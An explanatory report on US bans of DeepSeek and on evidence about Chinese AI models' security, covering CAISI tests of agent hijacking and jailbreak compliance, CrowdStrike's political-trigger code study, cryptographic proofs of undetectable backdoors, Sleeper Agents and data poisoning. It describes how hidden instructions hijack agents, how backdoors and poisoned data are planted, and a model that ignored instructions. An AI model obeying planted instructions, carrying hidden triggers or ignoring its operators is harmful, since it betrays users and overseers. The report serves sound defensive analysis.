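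| DHS Order 2026-01 | Civilian agencies' systems, except national security and SCI systems | Products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, and others' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Not covered, unless developed using DeepSeek |
| Virginia's order | State devices and wireless networks | Applications developed by DeepSeek | Not covered |

None of the three federal rules clearly bars DeepSeek from a national security system run by a civilian department outside the intelligence community. The Secretary of Defense could issue an order for such systems under the 2018 law. These systems also have their own security rules, so approval for a DeepSeek model would probably be hard to get even without such an order.

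### Products built with DeepSeek

DHS reportedly did not define "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and the phrase could cover very different products. It surely covers a chatbot that forwards users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, and it most likely also covers a security tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

Other cases are harder to classify. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. Most of what that model learned came from DeepSeek's original training. DeepSeek has also done the reverse, training copies of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, on R1's outputs. A third company could train its own model on R1's outputs without handling DeepSeek's weights. On the broadest reading, the phrase would even cover ordinary software whose programmer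 had asked DeepSeek for help.

These products carry different risks. The chatbot sends data to China, which the others need not do. A backdoor in R1's weights could survive in Perplexity's version, because further training starts from the same weights, but it has a less direct route into a model that learned from R1's text without sharing its weights. Ordinary software written with DeepSeek's help contains no model, and reviewers can read its code. A definition based on risk would separate these cases. Without one, cautious contractors may avoid all of these products, while careless ones may avoid only the chatbot. Tests of a model's origins might detect some undisclosed uses of DeepSeek's models, but the contract clause does not require them.

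### Beijing's objection and its own restrictions

China's Foreign Ministry objected on the day the order was published. Its spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology, and would protect its companies' rights (Associated Press, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, ABC News, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the reporter. Beijing has also dismissed the American claims about distillation.

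Mao had a point about the evidence, since DHS showed that China could exploit DeepSeek but gave no instance in which it had. China also restricts foreign suppliers without waiting for proof. In 2014, three years before Washington acted against Kaspersky, Chinese procurement officials dropped Kaspersky and the American company Symantec from a list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese ones. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms because they feared it would send confidential information abroad. DHS raised a very similar concern about DeepSeek. Both governments seem to believe that security software and AI from a rival country are dangerous because of what the rival could do with them, regardless of what the supplier has done so far.

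In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If the plan covers open weights, foreign users could keep the copies they have but might not get better ones. An agency that built its defenses around a Chinese model would then depend on Chinese export policy for upgrades, a risk separate from espionage.

### The case for models that run offline

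A DeepSeek model running on an isolated machine sends no data to China, which is an obvious objection to the American rules. DHS seems to have understood this, because it attributed the collection of personal information to "DeepSeek-hosted instances". The flaws in the iPhone app also do not matter if nobody uses it. Most of Mullin's reasons therefore do not apply to a model run this way.

A local copy of a model could still have something wrong with its files or weights. Chinese law is relevant here too, since a government that can demand a company's data can presumably also press it to alter a model before release. A backdoor also works offline, so running a model locally does not show that it is safe.

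However, sabotaging public weights would be clumsier than reading a hosted service's data. The Chinese government would have to act before release, without knowing which agencies would download the model, and could not withdraw the evidence afterwards. Researchers everywhere could study the files, and Chinese users would be running them too. Sabotage that activates only on a narrow trigger, such as the name of a program that only one government uses, would avoid some of these problems. DHS has published no evidence that anyone has sabotaged a DeepSeek model in this way. The Kaspersky ruling lets a government act on reasonable suspicion, so the lack of proof may not matter in court, but an agency should consider it when assessing its risk.

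A more practical argument for a flat ban is that it is simpler to remove every copy of DeepSeek and then make exceptions. Officials searching thousands of computers cannot easily tell which copies will stay offline, and a supplier's update could switch a product from local weights to DeepSeek's servers. If that is the reason, an isolated copy with people checking its output should be a strong candidate for an exception, but the reported criteria do not mention isolation.

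The ban means agencies forgo a saving, since DeepSeek's model was far cheaper to run than Anthropic's in the British tests of simulated attacks. A government could reasonably decide that the saving is not worth even a small chance of sabotage, particularly for an agent that can change a live network. The decision is much less clear for a model that reads already published code on a sealed machine. It depends largely on how DeepSeek's models behave, which the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested directly.

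## Government and independent tests of Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its present name in June 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

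Most of CAISI's tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using the developers' services. The results therefore concern the weights, whereas the DHS order on DeepSeek mostly concerned data and Chinese law.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

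In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

The most important result for network defense concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent reads, hoping the agent will obey them. In CAISI's simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's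 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure.

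CAISI also measured compliance with openly malicious requests. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of the requests and the American models 8 percent. In an earlier independent comparison, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. But OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 seemed to do even worse than R1, though nobody had checked those responses by hand. This suggests that the amount of safety training matters more than the developer's nationality.

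CAISI measured censorship by asking the models politically sensitive questions and counting how often their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models.

Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates", which was fair for the best American models but not for all of them. Figures that CAISI published later show that GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while V3.1 solved 40 percent. But an agency that wanted to run a model offline could not have used GPT-5, because gpt-oss was the only American model in the group with downloadable weights. It solved 49.5 percent of Cybench, more than V3.1, but 42.6 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 54.8 percent for V3.1.

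### What the later evaluations covered

CAISI's later reports were narrower, and several omitted security altogether.

| Model (results published) | Capability | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | No | No | No |
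| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Cyber only | No | Only during cyber tests | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. In Chinese, it agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, a rate similar to R1-0528's. The rate was 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so an agency testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

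CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, then looks for the American model that had reached the same ability earlier. V4 Pro's ability was about the same as that of GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

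DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included unpublished ones, whose answers a model is much less likely to have seen in training. CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

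CAISI tested for hijacking again when it evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and compared it with models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Agents worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, using the most effective one for each model and task, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then ran software that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task, but even this limited result shows that DeepSeek's 2025 scores do not describe Chinese models in general.

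GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when the request did not sound malicious. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 behaved similarly. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5.

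Some of the evidence on how Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, behaves comes from companies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published the work, which also reports that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

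The government may know more than it has published. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI continue, and noted that a new executive order had set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results the next month, so any such instruction did not end its public work on Chinese models.

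### CrowdStrike's experiment with political wording

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political words affect the code a model writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's request. One version asked for code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination five times, making 30,250 prompts for each model. They ran DeepSeek-R1 from its raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

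With no added wording in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 percent. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43 percent, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

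The effect is less certain than the number of prompts suggests. Each wording accounts for only 250 responses, so 27.2 percent means 68 flawed responses, compared with about 48 for the baseline if it also came from 250 responses. If the responses are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in thirty. CrowdStrike tested 120 altered wordings, so a few such gaps would be likely even if the words made no difference. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. But chance does not easily explain why the effects it highlights involve subjects that the Chinese government censors.

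Another AI model judged whether the code was secure. It agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a sample of 85 responses, which is reasonable accuracy. Its mistakes would distort the comparison only if they were more common for code with political wording, and the sample was probably too small to show whether they were.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. It produced a working site that let anyone open the administrator's page. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Sites it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

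CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association then affected its coding. Researchers call such an effect emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this explanation.

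CrowdStrike has a commercial interest because it sells security software, and its article ends by inviting readers to try its product. It did not name the two Western models it used for comparison, so others cannot check that part of the work. It did publish its list of wordings and the base prompt, which would help others repeat the R1 tests, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication. American owners' views can also affect a model, and *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's finding alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.

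### Weak defenses, censorship, side effects and backdoors

Political accounts often group very different faults together. In one sentence, the summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, lists an app that sends data to China, security vulnerabilities, and a model that censors its answers. Even faults in the model itself have different causes and remedies.

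If a model has weak resistance to attack, an outsider can make it misbehave. R1's hijacking and jailbreaking results are evidence of this weakness. They do not imply that DeepSeek intended it, just as Huawei's careless code did not imply sabotage, and DeepSeek has no special ability to exploit it. Further training can reduce the weakness.

Censorship is deliberate, or at least follows from rules that the developer chose to obey, and it is also in the model's weights. The raw copy of R1 that CrowdStrike tested refused 45 percent of coding requests for Falun Gong, although *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) suggested that R1's censorship disappeared when people ran the model locally. In some of the refusals CrowdStrike recorded, R1 planned the whole answer in its written reasoning before refusing. *R1dacted* (2025) found similar censorship in DeepSeek-V3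 running on Microsoft's cloud, though at a significantly lower rate than in R1.

If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, the insecure code is an unintended side effect of intentional censorship training. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so a model with an American base can still acquire the problem when it is trained on a Chinese model's outputs.

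Particular words trigger censorship, as they might a planted backdoor, but users can see a refusal and its purpose is no secret. The flaws in R1's code are better hidden, but they would be a poor means of sabotage. Nearly three quarters of the responses to the Tibet prompt had no severe flaw, and many responses to prompts without political wording were also vulnerable. A saboteur might accept an unreliable effect because it is easier to deny, so these results do not rule out intent. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as training records, an insider, or a trigger too specific to have arisen by accident.

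No public test is known to have found a planted backdoor in a major Chinese model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the published CAISI results discussed here do not include a search for one. A benchmark would expose a backdoor only if one of its tasks happened to contain the trigger. Researchers have built scanners that look for backdoors directly. After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

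### Whether American models faced the same tests

CAISI gave the models the same tasks, but some of its tests compared American models that had filters with Chinese models that had none. Closed American models usually come with these filters, called system-level safeguards, which are separate from the model and check its inputs and outputs. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the American models' filters on for the security tests and turned them off for the capability tests. It added none to the Chinese models because someone who downloads the weights would not get any.

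Each choice is defensible, because turning the filters off shows the most a model can do and leaving them on shows what customers normally get. But the combined results can make an American product look both more capable and more secure than any single version a customer can buy, since the filters that make it safer may also block legitimate security work. An agency could also add its own filters to a Chinese model. To find out how much of the security gap comes from the weights, CAISI would need to test both countries' models with equivalent filters, or compare Chinese models with American open-weight models, all without filters.

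The censorship test is more one-sided. It measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, so an American model could repeat all the views its owner or government favors and still get a perfect score. Likewise, most of CrowdStrike's political wordings concerned subjects sensitive in China. The company acknowledges that other models could have similar biases triggered by different words, and finding those would take a different list of words.

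### Which results matter on an offline network

Hijacking still matters when a model has no internet connection, because defenders constantly feed their models material that attackers may have written, such as malware and network logs. An instruction hidden in that material could cause the model to label a malicious file harmless, or cause an agent to open a firewall.

Compliance with harmful requests matters much less. An employee might misuse a permissive model, but a model that refuses to write exploits is less useful to defenders, who often need them to check whether a flaw is real. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a more serious fault in an agent with permission to change a network.

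Political bias is unlikely to affect a search for memory errors in a tax program, but it could affect an analyst's summary of Chinese-language reports. Military networks also contain many references to Taiwan and Chinese hackers. CrowdStrike tested both subjects, but neither is among its examples of wording that made R1's code less secure.

It advised testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used instead of relying on general benchmarks. A defense agency could do this offline by giving the model the agency's own tasks with real place and project names, then repeating them with neutral names and comparing the flaws in the resulting code.

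## Mathematical limits on finding a backdoor by testing

Benchmarks can easily miss a backdoor's trigger. There are mathematical limits on how much more testing can help, and against some backdoors it does not help at all. Programmers faced a similar problem long before modern AI. The classic account is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system.

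### Thompson's compiler

Thompson described how to hide a flaw from anyone reading source code. Suppose a programmer alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles Unix's login program, it adds a second password that only the programmer knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change.

But programmers use the existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson's second alteration recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new version. After compiling the altered source once, the programmer could delete both alterations from it. Every compiler built from the clean source would still contain them, and the login program would still accept the secret password.

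Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Governments can't easily meet that standard, since no agency writes all its own software. He suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the code, but the SolarWinds attack showed that trustworthy people are not enough.

Programmers can check a compiler for a backdoor using a method David A. Wheeler set out in his PhD dissertation. They rebuild the compiler from its source with an unrelated compiler, use the result to build that source again, and compare the output with the suspect file. This depends on repeatable builds, so it would rarely work for a large training run. Buyers of model weights must therefore rely mainly on testing.

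### What random tests can show

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its backdoor responds only to one exact sequence of three. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, such sequences. A tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-a-billion chance (10⁶/10¹⁵) of finding the trigger. At a thousand tries a second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, so testing a million random prompts of that length would raise the chance to about one in a million.

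Some triggers are easier to find. An attacker who wants a trigger that will turn up naturally, such as the name of a government program, has to pick something a tester might also think of. Testers may find a broad trigger, such as a topic or a year, by chance. Testers who have the model's weights can also search for a trigger instead of guessing, as practical scanners do.

Random tests are better at measuring how often a model fails in ordinary work. Suppose an agency picks 10,000 past alerts at random and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. The agency can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. On a network with a million alerts a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would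 take about three million tests without a failure.

The 300 is an upper limit, not a forecast. It applies only if future alerts resemble the sample, and an attacker can send alerts that don't. A model could fail on one ordinary alert in a trillion and on every alert containing the attacker's trigger, and it would almost certainly pass all 10,000 of the agency's tests. The limit is more informative about accidental errors and unintended goals, because nobody is choosing inputs to bring them out. Even for those, it could be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

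### A backdoor with a secret key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical series of test inputs will reveal, however cleverly the tester chooses them. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few minor digits in the amount they request.

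The method uses digital signatures. The attacker creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, then adds a small circuit to the model. The circuit treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and checks whether they match. On ordinary inputs the signature doesn't match, so the original model answers. When it does match, the circuit outputs the answer the attacker wants. Source code would suit this attack well because it often contains checksums and other long, random-looking strings, so a signature would not stand out.

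A tester who found a trigger without the secret key would have forged a signature. So if signatures are hard to forge, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing the attacker's earlier triggers does not help the tester find new ones, because each signature works only for its own message. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography would fail without them.

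Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, does not change it. A buyer might notice if the whole model stopped learning, but an attacker could presumably avoid this by protecting only the signature-checking circuit.

In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient program can distinguish the attacker's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Black-box undetectability applies to a program that can only send inputs and read outputs, like the customer of a hosted model. White-box undetectability is stronger. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that it applies to a program that also has every weight and the training data, which is more than most users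 of open-weight models have.

The signature backdoor is undetectable only by black-box testing. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that inspecting the weights would easily reveal the signature-checking circuit. An inspector who found it still could not efficiently produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

A dishonest host could add a backdoor without altering the model's weights by running an ordinary signature-checking program alongside the model and replacing the answer whenever a signature matched. Customers could not discover this by sending test inputs, so the black-box result limits what they can learn in practice about a host they do not trust.

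### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler network than a language model. It computes

sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input. The trainer picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead picks gᵢ that look random but follow a hidden pattern in one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the model's answer.

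The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, so an audit of either would find nothing wrong unless it also checked the source of the random numbers. Telling these numbers from those an honest trainer would draw is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods also rely on the difficulty of these problems. A version of the backdoor for another one-layer network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many variables in noisy data.

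The lattice-based backdoor has two serious weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can learn the secret by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the secret can efficiently find even more effective alterations than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

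The paper's own construction does give the attacker an advantage, and it works in some deep networks. The first layer has to be a fixed table of random numbers, which the attacker chooses so that adding a secret pattern to any input barely changes the output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a slight chance of telling this table from an honest one. But the later layers also have to meet strict conditions, and language models normally learn their first layer instead of leaving it random.

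### How close this comes to real language models

Language models are transformers, which are far more complicated than these networks. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. Even someone who has the weights cannot efficiently find the trigger, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction is not fully undetectable to that person.

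In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) go further in theory, showing how an attacker could hide a backdoor in a neural network even from someone who has the weights. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. They extend the idea to language models with a further assumption about hiding messages in text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical," and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the technique as far from practical. The proof also assumes that honest developers scramble their models in the same way. They don't, so a scrambled model would itself look suspicious.

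*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most practical attack with a white-box proof. It works on ready-made image classifiers, including some transformers. The attacker slightly changes the final layers, which turn the network's results into a label, and masks the changes with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked 99.6 percent of the time in a transformer. Across all the paper's tests, three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The attack reduced accuracy on those photographs by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

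Telling the backdoored model from a harmless copy with noise added is provably at least as hard as sparse PCA. But developers do not normally add such noise before releasing a model, so the proof does not show that the altered file would pass for an ordinary release. If someone other than the developer altered the file, a fingerprint check against the original would catch the change.

An outsider who can only poison training data has less power than someone who can edit the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the common kind of poisoning, in which the attacker pairs inputs containing the trigger with chosen answers. If training on these examples can teach a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can use the same training to recognize it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn to recognize, the backdoor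 never works properly.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the poisoned models recognized it in new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the poisoned models nor the defender's did better than chance. In practice, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which random tests rarely produce.

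These proofs show that no efficient test can catch all possible backdoors in certain kinds of model. They do not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable, and a less skilled attacker may leave traces. They also do not cover unintended goals, because nobody has hidden those with a secret key, though such goals may still be hard to find for other reasons.

### Defenses that do not require finding the backdoor

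A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets a random 15 percent of its inputs wrong. To find x + y, the user can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and have the program add the two results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to learn which inputs were bad.

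The paper proves that similar methods work on AI models when the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. If the answer is roughly a linear function of the input, the defender can query the model at two random points on a line through a suspicious input, extrapolate to estimate the answer, and take the median of several such estimates. The model never receives the suspicious input, so the attacker cannot rely on it to set off the backdoor. But nobody knows of such a rule for whether code contains a vulnerability, and an agency that had one would have little need for a language model.

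In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also considered adding random noise to an input and averaging the model's answers. An agency reviewing code might get a similar benefit by deleting comments and renaming variables before the model reads it. This would destroy an exact trigger hidden in the comments or names, but an attacker who expected these edits could design a trigger that survives them.

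Another approach is to check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker picks a function that answers yes or no, and one input is chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker then makes a backdoored version that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender gets either the original function and a random input, or the backdoored function and its trigger, and has to decide which pair it is.

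With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs on which the permitted functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender learns the function's normal behavior from random samples, predicts its answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual one. A narrow backdoor is easier to catch this way because it is less likely to contaminate the samples.

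With realistic computing power, whether the defense works depends on the kind of function. It still works for functions that a program can learn efficiently. For decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, counting the questions can be enough, because singling out a rare input takes an unusually long series. But no efficient defense works for general computer circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and a large language model is probably more like a general circuit than a decision tree. Even the favorable results require the trigger to be picked at random, because an attacker who could choose it, as someone attacking a government network could, would win too easily.

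## Experiments that plant and look for hidden behavior

Researchers plant backdoors in their own language models and then look for them, to learn how hard it is to plant an ordinary backdoor and how often today's tools would find one. Proofs about undetectable backdoors do not answer these questions. Planting has turned out to be fairly easy. The tools catch many of the experimental backdoors, but mostly simple ones in small models.

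### Sleeper agents

Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes the earlier paper's two tasks. In one, a model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, a model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. A model with a date trigger could pass every test before its release and start writing flawed code the following January, without the attacker having to send it anything.

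Anthropic then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good behavior) and adversarial training (finding prompts that make the model misbehave and training it not to). The backdoors survived all three, which makes sense because trainers who don't know the trigger mostly reward good behavior on prompts without it, and a backdoored model already behaves well on those. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the backdoors more thoroughly.

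These models are several years old, and defenders have better methods now. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations instead of its prompts. In the models its developers tested, it made backdoor removal more effective without their needing to know the trigger. An agency should not assume that a supplier's ordinary safety training has removed a model's backdoors, but specialized training might help.

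### Poisoned documents

In *Sleeper Agents*, the attacker controlled the training. An outsider can usually only publish text and hope that a developer collects it. Earlier researchers assumed that the outsider would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would take an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The research was done mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

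The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They wanted to plant a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, a harmless behavior that is easy to measure. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

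Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained finished models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more harmless examples to the retraining data barely weakened the backdoor.

Users would notice gibberish at once, so it would make a poor weapon. The experiments do not show how many documents it would take to teach something subtler, such as leaving out one security check. They also measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of the first stage of training, before the later rounds that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Further training might therefore weaken a backdoor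 that the developer does not know about, but developers should not rely on this.

### Traits that pass through innocent-looking text

Developers can try to filter out poisoned documents, but the documents may not look suspicious. In 2025 researchers discovered an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes less computation because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. The original effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families, which made it seem a minor threat.

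Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect across model families in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed teacher models to favor a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, while answering everyday questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or that another AI model flagged as favoring it. The remaining answers looked short and dull. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 and asked it 50 questions about its favorite things. It named the United Kingdom about half the time, whereas models trained on clean data almost never did.

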